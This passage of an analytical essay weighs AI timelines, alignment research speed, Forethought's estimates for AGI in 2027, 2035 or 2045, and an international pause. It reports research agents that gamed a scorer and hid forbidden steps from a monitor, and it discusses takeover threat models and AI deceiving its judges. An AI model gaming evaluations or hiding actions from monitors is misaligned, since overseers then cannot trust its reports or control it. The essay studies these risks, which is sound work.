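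He would use them partly for ordinary alignment research, attempts to halt capability research and explaining the danger. His most distinctive proposal is to raise human intelligence. If alignment is too hard for people as they are, but enhanced people could solve it, producing them a year sooner is worth almost as much as delaying AGI by a year. Some methods would be slow. A technique that works on embryos, for example, would produce its first adult researchers about twenty years after it is ready, which is too late if AGI arrives in 2035 but not if it arrives in 2075.

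Yudkowsky warned in 2013 that even if faster economic growth brought enhanced intelligence sooner, it might not help, because it would also bring unfriendly AI sooner. The warning doesn't apply if only AI research is stuck, since biologists can keep working on enhanced intelligence while AI researchers wait for ideas. A general stagnation would slow both, so late AGI is better if the cause is a difficulty specific to AI than if it is a poor economy.

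Benson-Tilsen also proposes what he calls confrontation-worthy empathy, which means understanding AGI developers so thoroughly that someone could tell them their success would kill everyone and they would take it in. Benson-Tilsen admits that this is an extremely high bar and may require skills nobody has yet.

He also explains why people might waste the extra time. Suppose nearly everybody believes that AGI is coming within ten years. Each funder funds only the few projects it ranks highest, all of which would help within ten years, so a project that would take thirty gets nothing. Researchers notice and stop proposing such projects. This can happen even if the belief is reasonable. If AGI then arrives in 2060, humanity may have spent more than three decades working only on projects meant to help within ten years.

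Benson-Tilsen's view is in tension with Yudkowsky's argument of 2013. If AGI also depends on insights that must come one after another, capability research loses some of the advantage that Yudkowsky thought it had. Whether safety research finished first would then depend on the lengths of the two sequences and on luck. Benson-Tilsen suggests starting a model of AGI's arrival from Erlang distributions, which describe how long it takes for a given number of successive random events to occur. Suppose that AGI needs three more ideas, each of which takes ten years on average. The average wait is 30 years, but there is a 19% chance that all three arrive within 15 years and a 58% chance that they arrive within 30. A theory of safety that takes exactly 30 years would therefore come too late more often than not. Nobody would know in advance when the ideas would arrive, and the theory would have to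 be ready within 15 years to be in time in about four cases out of five.

### A later AGI may be a different kind of AI

If AGI is late because it requires new ideas, those ideas could also make it less safe. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, argues that such systems could be much harder to align than language models. A language model first learns to imitate human writing, and so picks up human habits of judgement, including many decent ones. An AI that learned mostly by trial and error, in pursuit of a reward, would not start with those habits. If the ideas that produce AGI move away from imitation, much of the safety research of the 2020s might be of little use.

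The change could also come quickly if, as in Lifland's example, a single missing idea arrives when computing power is already plentiful. One forum commenter estimated that a training run using about as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime costs roughly $200,000, and expected the price to fall to about $30,000 within five years. By 2055, a hardware shortage would be unlikely to delay a better method for long.

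This doesn't make late AGI worse than early AGI on the whole. A new method might build on language models and keep some of what they learned from people. The kind of abstract theory Yudkowsky wanted should apply to many sorts of AI, and so should a regulator's experience inspecting dangerous projects.

### Handing unfinished research to AI

Until now, humans have had to do theoretical research themselves. In his essay on long-horizon research, Nesov argues that they could leave some of it to AI. Even a very incomplete theory could help people choose problems for the first AIs capable of research, so they would rely less on the AIs' own judgement about what matters. He therefore thinks it is worth pursuing ideas that humans alone could not make practical for decades, even if takeoff is only years away. If he is right, long timelines lose part of their advantage, because researchers need only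 take a theory far enough for AI to finish it.

A reader, Charbel-Raphaël, replied that short timelines probably still reduce the usefulness of such work by a factor of ten. The work also takes time away from existing systems and policy, and if the theory is wrong, it might lead the AIs astray. He also wondered whether theorists find the argument attractive because it gives them a reason to keep doing what they already do.

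Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) raised the question of whether models that help build their successors can also help alignment research keep up. That August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported an experiment on part of this question in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). They had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten known faults in small language models with about two to seven billion parameters. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and obeying disguised harmful requests.

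For each fault, four agents first surveyed the literature, then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, describe it in a short paper before seeing any results, and submit its code to a monitoring model, which rejected methods that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. If the code was approved, the agent trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program then ran three to five tests and measured how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the method had closed on each. It gave the method an overall score of zero if even one test showed no improvement, and disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities. The agents could see each other's scores and build on each other's code.

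For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The best methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while human researchers closed 20%. The human figure comes from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who each had up to eight hours to develop a method. On the seven faults for which these people submitted ideas, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favors the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores.

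The experiment matters for Yudkowsky's argument because the agents' work was partly sequential. They learned from earlier attempts, and each tried a new method roughly every hour and a half. Sequential research requires a certain number of steps, and how many years it takes depends on how long each step takes. If AI could do every step of the 30-year theory ten times as fast, the theory would take three years.

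But the faults in this study are unusually easy to work on. Chen and colleagues chose them because good tests already existed, unlike for problems such as supervising an AI that is more capable than its supervisors, where nobody has a reliable way to score an answer. A theory of stable self-improvement is much more like the second kind of problem. Improvements from training against only one test did not carry over to others, so the agents' success depended on people having already worked out several good ways to measure each fault. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, which the researchers detected and excluded. Some resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, and others hid forbidden steps from the monitor. Such tricks would be harder to catch in research that only human judgement can assess. An earlier version of the paper claimed in its title that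 automated researchers can "reliably" mitigate alignment failures, and the later one limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures.

A result from Chen and colleagues bears directly on Nesov's proposal. They started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two groups did about equally well. This doesn't show that agents can do without unfinished human work, because both groups began by reading the same human literature. The agents also had tests to tell them whether they were on the right track, which alignment theory lacks.

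Automation also speeds up capability research, which usually has clearer measures of success than safety research, so AGI could arrive quickly even after decades of slow progress. After 20 years in the slow world of the first example, capability researchers have done 400 of their 1,000 units, and safety researchers have ten years of work left at their current pace. If AI tools then make capability work ten times as fast, AGI arrives in three years instead of 30, and safety researchers would have to work more than three times as fast to finish in time.

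### Dung's argument, given more time

Leonard Dung's argument that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 has four main premises, and extra time affects them very differently.

Dung first argues that it is practically possible by 2100 to build AI capable of disempowering humanity, given how capable AI already is and how fast it is improving. Slow research makes this less likely only if it delays such AI until after 2100. Benson-Tilsen's forecast gives that a substantial probability, but the delay alone would only postpone the risk. The extra time could help if people used it to secure computer networks and guard against engineered diseases, because an AI would then have to be more capable to overpower humanity.

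His next premise is that if such AI is possible, somebody will build it, because the incentives are strong and coordination is hard. Scientific difficulty doesn't change these incentives. Governments might use the extra years to agree on limits, but then they would be delaying AGI on purpose, which is a different scenario from this one.

Dung then argues that somebody will build a powerful AI that is misaligned, since alignment looks like a hard technical problem and many groups may try. Extra time is most likely to help here, whether it goes into theory, better tests or smarter researchers. A critic on a forum thought the problem was easier than Dung supposed. The critic said that GPT-4 already followed most instructions as intended, and that people could use each generation of aligned AI to help align the next. Dung answered that the difficulty was getting an AI to adopt human values, not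 to understand them. A sufficiently powerful system that had learned to earn human approval might do so by deceiving the people who judge it.

The remaining premise is that a misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity, because power is useful for almost any goal. If so, this will be true whenever AGI arrives. The same critic argued that parties with different goals usually trade instead of fighting, because war is destructive. Another reader doubted that humans, as the weaker side, could ever trust the AIs to keep such a bargain after the AIs grew even stronger. Dung accepted that if AIs preferred compromise, people might lose control without being oppressed or killed, which would still be a bad outcome by the standard used here.

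Suppose, for illustration, that each premise has a 90% probability given the ones before it. The conclusion then has a probability of about 66%. If decades of research affect only the premise about misaligned AI, they must lower its probability from 90% to below 69% to make disempowerment by this route less likely than not. That seems possible, but Dung notes that aligning the first AGI isn't enough. Every later AGI must also be aligned, unless existing AGIs can stop the misaligned ones. Computers also keep getting cheaper while researchers look for the missing ideas, so many more groups may be able to use those ideas once they are found.

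## AGI in 2027, 2035 or 2045: how good survival would be

Even if researchers solve alignment in time, the future depends on whom the aligned AI serves and what they want. The 2022 forecasts cover only whether AI causes a catastrophe. Forethought's January 2026 research note also considers how good the future would be if humanity avoids an AI takeover. It estimates that this future would be best if AGI arrives in about 2035, and worse if it arrives in 2027 or 2045. If that is right, a long delay could make a takeover less likely but also make the future worse if humanity avoids one.

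### Three dates and three worlds

The note compares worlds in which AI fully automates its own research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Only 2045 falls after the 2040 threshold for a long timeline.

If AGI arrives in 2027, one of today's leading American companies very likely builds it first. Progress comes mostly from better software, so it is rapid, and one company or government could gain a decisive strategic advantage. Few industries outside software use AI heavily, no binding international agreement covers AI, and people have little time to use the first human-level AIs for safety work before superintelligence arrives.

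If AGI arrives in 2035, the United States is still more likely to lead, but China has a substantial chance, especially if it can make its own advanced chips. Other firms or a government project may have overtaken today's leading companies, perhaps after a slump in the industry. Institutions will have had about a decade to get used to AI at roughly the level of early 2026, and to its use in propaganda and dangerous biology.

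If AGI arrives in 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead, and AI will have long been an ordinary part of the economy. Takeoff will probably be slower than it would have been in 2027 or 2035, and people may be able to use large numbers of human-level AI workers during it.

### Why takeover may be less likely in 2045

Extra years give money and people time to accumulate. Forethought estimates that effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the work on AI safety, has grown by 10% to 25% a year, and thinks similar growth could continue for another 10 or 20 years. At those rates, the movement's resources would multiply by 5.6 to 56 between 2027 and 2045. But resources can also disappear. When Forethought estimated past growth in funding, it had to subtract $16.5 billion expected from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022.

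Governments and other funders would also have more time to notice the danger. But people who work on AI safety are now closely connected to the leading companies, and would probably lose much of this influence if a government took over the main project or the main project were Chinese.

By 2045, society will also know more than it did in 2027, after 18 more years of progress in mathematics, cybersecurity, philosophy and other fields, partly with the help of AI.

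Forethought's remaining reason is that takeoff will probably be slower if AGI arrives later. Whatever makes AI hard to improve could both delay AGI and slow the progress that follows. Forethought also argues from the feedback loops through which AI can speed up its own progress, which are improving software, designing better chips and expanding chip production. Software improves fastest, and Forethought expects AI to automate the faster loops first. An early takeoff would therefore rely mostly on software, while a late one would depend more on building factories, which is slower.

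The speed of AI progress matters because the most practical safeguards use weaker, trusted models to constrain stronger ones. The weaker models can monitor the stronger ones, help train them and protect critical computer systems from them. If capabilities jump too quickly, the trusted models will be too weak to do this.

A simulation by Kokotajlo's group, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), also links early AGI to fast takeoff. In the fastest simulated takeoffs, each doubling of AI's capabilities takes less time than the last. This usually requires AI's "research taste" (its skill at choosing experiments and learning from them) to improve faster than new ideas become harder to find. If that difficulty grows very quickly, progress is likely to be slow both before and after AGI.

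Kokotajlo himself isn't sure that later AGI means a slower takeoff. He suspects that a late takeoff might be extremely fast, because a huge amount of computing power will be available by then and the first methods to reach AGI will probably use it inefficiently. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a similar effect, in which a lab that slows down while its stock of chips keeps growing reaches each later level of capability with more computing power. Takeoff is therefore more likely to be slow if AGI was delayed by a shortage of chips than by a missing idea. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that even very early AGI could lead to a gradual takeoff.

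The objection Forethought finds most convincing is that superintelligence is more likely to come from today's comparatively safe methods if it arrives soon. This resembles Byrnes's worry about brain-like AI. Forethought still thinks the overall risk of takeover is quite likely to be lower on longer timelines, but the note doesn't estimate that risk for any of its dates.

### Four conditions for a near-best future

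The note puts numbers on the value of a future without takeover, using a scale from 0 (the value of the future after an AI takeover) to 1 (the value of the best achievable future). For simplicity, the authors assume that nearly all the expected value comes from the chance of reaching a "near-best" future. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) defines this as a future with at least 90% of the value of the best feasible one. The best feasible future is what humanity would achieve if things went exceptionally well, at the 99.99th percentile.

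A near-best future has to meet four conditions. The authors estimate the probability of each on the assumption that humanity has avoided takeover and met the conditions above it in this list:

- **No extreme concentration of power.** Fewer than 20 people do not end up controlling almost all the world's resources in the next century or so, for example through a coup that uses AI.
- **No other catastrophe.** No war, engineered pandemic or similar disaster wipes out humanity or damages civilisation enough to make the far future worse.
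- **Good enough values.** Power belongs to enough people whose values would lead to a near-best future if they reflected on them well.
- **No failure of reflection or bargaining.** People do not fix their values too early, suppress important ideas or absorb corrupting ones, and groups that want different things manage to strike good deals.

The authors, whom the note calls Mia and Will, made separate estimates.

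| | Mia, 2027 | Mia, 2035 | Mia, 2045 | Will, 2027 | Will, 2035 | Will, 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| No failure of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
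| Product given in the note | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Mia's four factors for 2045 multiply to about 0.157, not 0.14, and rounding to the nearest per cent can't explain the gap. Will's factors for 2045 multiply to 0.042 instead of 0.043, which hardly matters. With the corrected figure, Mia's 2035 is 1.75 times as good as her 2045, instead of the 1.93 given in the note, but the order of her three dates stays the same.

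The risk of other catastrophes barely affects the result. A later date means more years of exposure to war and engineered diseases before superintelligence, but also more time to prepare defences and negotiate treaties. Mia adds that a very sudden takeoff might prevent a war, because one side could win before the other realised it had a reason to fight.

Mia and Will disagree most about values, where Mia's estimate for 2027 is 57% and Will's is 16%. Will gives some weight to the possibility that very few sets of values are good enough, and that only people who already sympathise with something like utilitarianism, which judges outcomes by total wellbeing, hold such values. Mia worries more that people in a hurry would lock in values that are not quite right. Both give their highest estimate for 2035.

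Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* points out that a narrow target isn't always hard to hit. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because engineers aim for flight. The estimates for values and bargaining are largely guesses about whether enough people will aim for a near-best future and whether everyone else will let them achieve it.

Mia's figure for reflection in 2045 is low mainly because she thinks liberal democracy and open societies are most likely to prevail if AGI comes in about 2035, and because she worries more on long timelines that AI will change people's values in ways they would not endorse. There is also a selection effect. A society that gets through a sudden takeoff in 2027 without a coup, a catastrophe or a takeover must be unusually competent, so it will probably handle the remaining problems well too. Getting through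 a slower takeoff in 2045 would be easier, so it would be weaker evidence of competence. This effect raises the estimate for 2027 relative to 2045, but it doesn't mean that early AGI makes anyone wiser.

### Whether an authoritarian state would lead

Forethought attributes the low value of 2045 mainly to the greater influence of authoritarian governments such as China's. This influence is clearest in the estimates for concentration of power. For 2045, Mia gives China a 50% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage and the United States 35%. She thinks extreme concentration of power would follow in about half of the Chinese cases and 7% of the American ones. The total risk is 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.35 × 0.07, or about 27%, close to the 25% that her table implies. Nearly all of it comes from the Chinese cases. For 2027, most of the risk comes from the United States, because she gives it an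 85% chance of gaining such an advantage and a 22% risk of a coup if it does.

Slower takeoff is one reason Mia's estimate of the American coup risk is much lower for 2045. If Kokotajlo's suspicion is correct and the coup risk stays at 22%, her estimated chance of avoiding extreme concentration in 2045 falls from about 73% to 67%.

But concentration of power alone can't explain why Mia rates 2045 so low. Even if that risk were zero, her other three factors would multiply to 0.209, no better than her total for 2027. Her largest drop between 2035 and 2045 is in reflection and bargaining, and it's unclear how much of that is due to China. Will even credits Mia with the argument that tight state control over information might protect people from harmful ideas, which would favor a Chinese lead.

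Will's largest drop is in good enough values, where a Chinese lead matters more. He thinks a Chinese lead would make it much more likely that power ends up with a small group, even if that group has more than 20 members, and a small group is less likely to include anyone with the right values. His ranking of 2027 and 2045 also depends heavily on who leads. He gives the United States an 80% chance of beating China to AGI if it arrives in 2035, and 50% if it arrives in 2045. If the 2045 figure were also 80%, his estimate of the chance of avoiding extreme concentration would rise to about 86%, and 2045 would rank slightly above 2027 even with his other estimates unchanged.

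Epoch AI reports that American developers have built every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts American computing power for AI at roughly 16 times China's.

Chinese companies have kept the gap small partly by adopting methods that American labs have already proven and by training on the outputs of American models. Copying can keep a country close to the leader but can't put it ahead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that without such help Chinese companies would be 13 or 14 months behind instead of six or seven.

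China's access to chips is also fragile. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that remote access provides nearly a quarter of the country's computing power for AI and smuggled chips another fifth. Tighter controls on chips and on learning from American models could widen the gap to as much as nine months, according to Ahmed (2026) in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

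These figures are better evidence about 2027 than about 2045. Nineteen years may be enough for China to build a competitive chip industry, though it has a long way to go. The Chinese manufacturer CXMT now makes a type of advanced memory that South Korean firms began shipping in 2022, but Hindustan Times reports that only a fifth of its output is usable. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, and more and more of them stay to work there. Forethought also thinks China may be better at expanding industrial production quickly, which would be a large advantage if late takeoffs depend on making chips. An even chance of a Chinese lead in 2045 seems a reasonable guess.

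China may also not stay authoritarian, and the United States may not stay democratic. Mia and Will both put the risk of extreme concentration under a dominant China at about 50%, and neither lowers it for later dates. But South Korea and Taiwan each moved from dictatorship to free elections in about a decade. Democracies can also become dictatorships, a risk that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts took seriously. A Chinese lead in 2045 might therefore be less dangerous than Mia and Will assume, and an American lead more dangerous.

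The authors don't put much trust in their numbers. They say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked 2027 first, and Mia describes several of her estimates as "illegible guesses". They had expected the future to be better on longer timelines, because short ones seemed so chaotic. They changed their minds partly because they hadn't fully appreciated how much more likely a Chinese lead becomes as timelines lengthen. They think their most important point is that anyone comparing dates should ask how good survival would be as well as how likely it is.

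### How much safer 2045 would have to be

Let P be the probability that humanity avoids takeover and K the value of the future if it does. Since a takeover counts as zero on Forethought's scale, the expected value of the future for each AGI date is P × K. AGI in 2045 is better than AGI in 2027 if its higher P outweighs any reduction in K.

On Mia's corrected figures, humanity must be 34% more likely to avoid takeover in 2045 than in 2027 for the later date to be as good overall, or 50% more likely using the product in the note. On Will's figures, it need only be 2% to 4% more likely. For example, if humanity has a 50% chance of avoiding takeover in 2027, its chance in 2045 must be at least 67% to 75% by Mia's estimates, but only 51% or 52% by Will's.

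Mia's figures also imply that if AGI in 2027 has more than about a 75% chance of avoiding takeover, it would be better than AGI in 2045, even if AGI in 2045 carried no takeover risk. On her view, long timelines appeal mainly to people who think early AGI would probably end in takeover.

Lifland's 2022 thread offers a rough test. The table compares its forecasts for AGI in 2025–2030 and in 2040–2060.

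| | No catastrophe, 2025–2030 | No catastrophe, 2040–2060 | Later chance divided by earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median answer | 25% | 54% | 2.16 |
| Kokotajlo | 10% | 50% | 5.00 |
| Habryka | 8% | 13% | 1.63 |
| Greenblatt | 47% | 70% | 1.49 |
| Lifland | 40% | 50% | 1.25 |
| Grace | 88% | 92% | 1.05 |

On Will's figures, all six ratios are high enough for 2045 to beat 2027, though Grace's only just is. On Mia's corrected figures, Lifland's and Grace's ratios are too low, and Greenblatt's is also slightly too low if Mia's product for 2045 really is 0.14. The later Metaculus forecasts give a ratio of 1.68, which is high enough in every case.

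AGI in 2045 would be better than AGI in 2035 only if avoiding takeover were about 1.6 times as likely on Will's figures, or 1.75 times as likely on Mia's corrected ones. The median answers in the thread put the chance of avoiding takeover at 35% for AGI in the 2030s and 54% for 2040–2060, a ratio of 1.54. The Metaculus forecasts give a ratio of 1.17. On these numbers, some delay beyond 2027 looks valuable, but waiting from 2035 to 2045 adds too little safety to make up for the lower value of the future.

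The comparison is loose because the two sources measure different things. The forecasters estimated the risk of any existential catastrophe caused by AI. Some may have included an AI-assisted coup or a war over AI, which Forethought counts separately, so multiplying their numbers by Forethought's could count the same danger twice. The forecasters also gave one figure for each period, and the balance between China and the United States could change a great deal during the 20 years from 2040 to 2060, which they treat as a single period.

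### A near-best future and a good outcome

The 2045 values of 0.14 and 0.043 are estimates of how often humanity would reach a near-best future. Most of the futures that miss this standard need not involve extinction or permanent disempowerment, so the low values are not proof that most long timelines end badly.

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live happily on Earth or beyond it. They are free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others, bargaining has replaced war, and nature has recovered. Even this future could fall far short of a near-best one if, for example, people left most of the reachable universe unused, treated digital minds as property, or pursued the wrong idea of wellbeing.

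Moorhouse and MacAskill use gambles to compare the value of different futures. A near-best future is more than twice as good as another future if a 50–50 gamble between the near-best future and near-term extinction is better than getting the other future for certain. Many people would surely refuse to risk extinction when they could have the common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their view isn't intuitively obvious, but conclude that it is probably right. A participant in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* said that a future worth only a tiny fraction of the best feasible one could still be far better than the world today.

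The common-sense utopia may also look like the comfortable disempowerment that Nesov warns about, because humanity might use only a small part of the universe in both cases. But a society that stays small by choice can change its mind, unlike a disempowered one, and it is a good outcome however much value it wastes.

*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes "Surviving", which means avoiding extinction, permanent disempowerment and similar catastrophes, from "Flourishing", the value of the future if we survive. MacAskill thinks, roughly, that humanity has more than an 80% chance of surviving this century, but that the future will be less than 10% as good as it could be. Someone with these views expects a good outcome in the sense used in the two claims about timelines, but also expects humanity to miss most of what it could achieve.

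The estimates for concentration of power and other catastrophes are more relevant to whether long timelines end badly. Suppose that these two outcomes and AI takeover are always bad, and that no other outcomes are. If AGI arrives in 2045 and humanity avoids takeover, the chance of a good outcome is 71% on Mia's figures and 76% on Will's. For good outcomes to be more likely than bad ones, the chance of avoiding takeover must be above about 70% on Mia's figures or 65% on Will's. The forum median of 54% is below both thresholds and implies that about 40% of these futures end well. The Metaculus forecast of 84% is above both and implies that about 60% to 64% do.

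These percentages could be too low, because humanity might recover from some of the wars and pandemics, and rule by a handful of people might not last. They could also be too high, because they leave out the possibility that humans gradually lose their influence to AI without any takeover.

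## A deliberate international pause

Forethought rates a late AGI poorly largely because China would have time to catch up with the United States while both kept building. If both countries agreed to stop, neither could use the extra years to overtake the other. But a pause doesn't make AGI harder to build, so people will face the same danger when the pause ends unless they use the time well.

### What MIRI and Nesov would halt

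In *The Problem*, MIRI calls for a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence and tight control over what developers need to build it. The ban would last at least until scientists agree that humanity can build superintelligence without destroying itself. If governments don't respond aggressively soon, MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90%.

MIRI thinks that a superintelligence made with anything like current methods would kill everyone, including its makers, whether they worked for a company, a democracy or a dictatorship. It therefore sees no benefit in the "right" country building one first, and thinks that rules covering only the United States and a few allies would fail.

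MIRI wants governments to start with an "off switch", a system that would let them shut down the most advanced AI projects or ban such work. They would identify everyone doing this work, track the hardware, and confine advanced development to a few monitored and secured sites. They would also decide in advance who can order a shutdown and how to carry it out. MIRI hopes that people who reject a ban would still support the off switch, because it could also stop smaller accidents, such as AI systems stuck in loops that slow down the internet. Delay makes all this harder, since a shutdown will cost more once the economy depends on AI.

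Verifying a pause would mostly mean monitoring hardware. The largest training runs need many thousands of specialised chips, which come from a few factories and use so much electricity that a data centre full of them is hard to hide. Inspectors could count the chips and check what they were computing. Smugglers already get many chips past American export controls, but a treaty that China had signed might work better, because inspectors could enter Chinese data centres. Ideas are much harder to track than chips, since a new algorithm can fit on a laptop or in somebody's memory.

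The pause would mainly provide time for alignment research, which MIRI can easily imagine taking several generations of researchers. One reason is that MIRI doesn't trust experiments on weaker systems. An AI with no real chance of seizing power may behave well for that reason alone, so researchers would need a theory that predicts what it will do when it has that chance. The first proper test of that theory might kill everyone. MIRI also doesn't think money can replace time. It doubts that a well-funded crash programme would recognise a safe solution, because very few people can tell a good proposal from a fatal one, and the programme would have to let them reject every proposal if necessary.

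Nesov thinks in centuries, as his example of a thousand-year wait shows. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, he thinks the main remaining argument for hurrying is that people alive today would otherwise lose the chance of much longer and healthier lives. He suspects that few people really hold this view, because so few arrange for cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope that later technology can revive them. This is weak evidence, because someone can doubt cryonics, as one of his readers did, and still expect AGI to cure diseases. Anthropic's Dario Amodei gives a personal version of the argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

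The lives lost to delay don't make the final outcome bad in the sense used for the two claims, but they would make a long pause harder to sustain, because every generation would have to give up benefits that only its descendants might receive.

### Defection and secret work

A government that shared MIRI's beliefs would see nothing to gain by breaking the ban, because it would expect to die with everyone else. But one that thought alignment was easy might see a chance to dominate the world. The agreement therefore depends heavily on whichever powerful member is most optimistic about alignment. If that member left, the others would have to race against it, pressure it or use force.

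A country could also stay in the agreement and cheat. Its researchers might test new ideas on a few hundred chips, which would be much harder for inspectors to detect than a giant data centre. Even permitted research could help a secret project, since alignment researchers who learn how models work may also learn how to make them more capable, so a strict treaty would have to limit what they publish.

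Inspection has already proved difficult among companies that volunteered for it, and rival armed forces would have much more to hide. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks they have not fully kept the promise, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to hide.

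### Better algorithms

Chip controls become less effective as algorithms improve. Suppose that training AGI takes 100,000 chips today, and that better algorithms cut the computing power needed by two-thirds each year, which is close to Epoch AI's past estimate for language models. After ten years, the requirement would have fallen by a factor of 3 to the power of 10, or about 59,000, to fewer than two chips.

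A pause that limited research would slow this progress. Researchers find and test many improvements through large experiments, which a treaty could forbid, and fewer people would enter a field where so little of the work was legal. The next table shows how many chips the same run would need at different rates of progress.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | After 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|
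| 3 times | fewer than 2 | less than 1 |
| 1.5 times | about 1,700 | less than 1 |
| 1.3 times | about 7,300 | about 38 |
| 1.1 times | about 39,000 | about 5,700 |

These figures are only illustrative. Algorithms can't improve forever, and some improvements may help only in very large runs, but better chips would reduce the numbers further. Still, the figures suggest that a ten-year pause could rely on monitoring data centres if it also slowed research on algorithms substantially, while a thirty-year pause would have to almost stop that research.

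Faster progress also makes small-scale cheating dangerous. If the computing power needed for a training run falls by two-thirds each year, a country that starts with a sixteenth of what it needs could carry out the run after about two and a half years without acquiring another chip. China has roughly a sixteenth of the United States' computing power.

A fixed limit on computing power would thus become too loose. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a Spanish-language summary of Amodei's proposals, reports that he wants American law to block models whose capabilities pass certain levels without matching improvements in safety, rather than cap computing power. Such a rule wouldn't go out of date as algorithms improved. But inspectors can count chips before training starts, while they can measure a model's capabilities only after some training. Amodei also hasn't proposed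 any specific levels.

### An early end, or an end that never comes

MIRI's several generations of researchers might span sixty years. A pause would have an even chance of lasting that long if its risk of collapse stayed at about 1.2% a year. At 5% a year, it would have less than a one in twenty chance. To have an even chance of lasting Nesov's thousand years, it would need a risk of about 0.07% a year, and few political arrangements have ever been so stable.

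The ban's success could weaken support for it. If it worked, there would be no new accidents with more powerful AI to remind people why they had accepted it. Voters who had never seen a dangerous system would still know they were giving up cures and income. Alignment researchers might also report only slow progress, and their funders might lose patience.

Governments could instead enforce a pause so thoroughly that nobody could ever end it. Inspectors have to watch a limited number of large buildings to stop a training run that needs 100,000 chips, but if a run needs only 38, they'd have to watch offices, universities and perhaps homes. They'd also have to watch what researchers read and write to keep algorithms from improving. Officials could use the same powers against their political opponents. Those who controlled the few sites where advanced AI work remained legal might also gain a decisive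 strategic advantage.

Inspectors have visited nuclear and chemical plants for decades without governing anyone, so international enforcement need not lead to tyranny. But a nuclear weapons programme needs rare materials and large plants, however clever its designers are, whereas better algorithms could reduce the hardware needed for AGI. Enforcement would then have to be more intrusive, so the risk of tyranny is closely tied to progress in algorithms. A pause that controlled chips early and discouraged research on algorithms could remain much less intrusive than one that tried to recover control after methods that needed little computing power had spread.

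Suppose that defection, secret work, more efficient algorithms, an early end and tyranny each have a 15% chance of ruining the pause, given that none of the others has. The pause then succeeds only 44% of the time. Some of the other 56% of futures may still end well, because a pause that collapses after twenty years still leaves twenty years of safety research. Greenblatt put the risk of AI takeover at only 7% in his plan with strong cooperation and ten years of preparation. Long timelines that result from a well-run pause may be an exception to the rule that most long timelines end badly.

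### Hardware overhang

During a pause, manufacturers might keep making chips and researchers might keep having ideas. If developers used all these chips and ideas at once when the pause ended, AI would improve much more suddenly than if nobody had paused. The unused computing power is called a hardware overhang.

OpenAI made a similar argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), writing that many people at the company thought the safest combination was short timelines and a slow takeoff. If AGI came soon, coordination seemed easier, and takeoff would probably be slower because there would be less spare computing power. A slow takeoff would give people more time to adapt to AI and to learn from experience how to make it safe.

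Suppose, for illustration, that larger budgets, better chips and better algorithms normally make the most powerful possible training run ten times as powerful each year. During a ten-year pause, chips and algorithms still improve, but only enough to double this potential each year. By the end it has grown 1,024-fold, about three years of normal progress. If developers use up this overhang within a few months, the world has only those months with the intermediate systems instead of about three years. It still reaches every level of capability at least seven years later than it would have without a pause.

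Whether this trade is good depends on how safety is achieved. Lifland's route through strong governance requires a long period with systems just below the dangerous level, which a sudden jump in capabilities would remove. MIRI expects little from experiments on such systems and wants time for theory, so it would value seven extra years more than gradual progress.

Governments could also reduce the overhang by restricting the production of AI chips, as the control over inputs that MIRI proposes would allow. If the potential grew by only 20% a year, ten years would store up less than ten months of normal progress. Governments could then lift the restrictions in steps, spreading that progress over several years. Both measures require a pause that governments end on purpose. If the pause collapses, nobody can release the stored progress slowly, so the overhang is most dangerous in futures where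 the pause has failed. A short pause with a known end date is also a poor way to avoid a jump, because companies can keep building data centres and collecting data until they are allowed to train again.

OpenAI's statement of 30 November 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*, still calls it imperative to build smarter AI, but proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. These limits could change as safety techniques and people's own abilities improve. Developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future.

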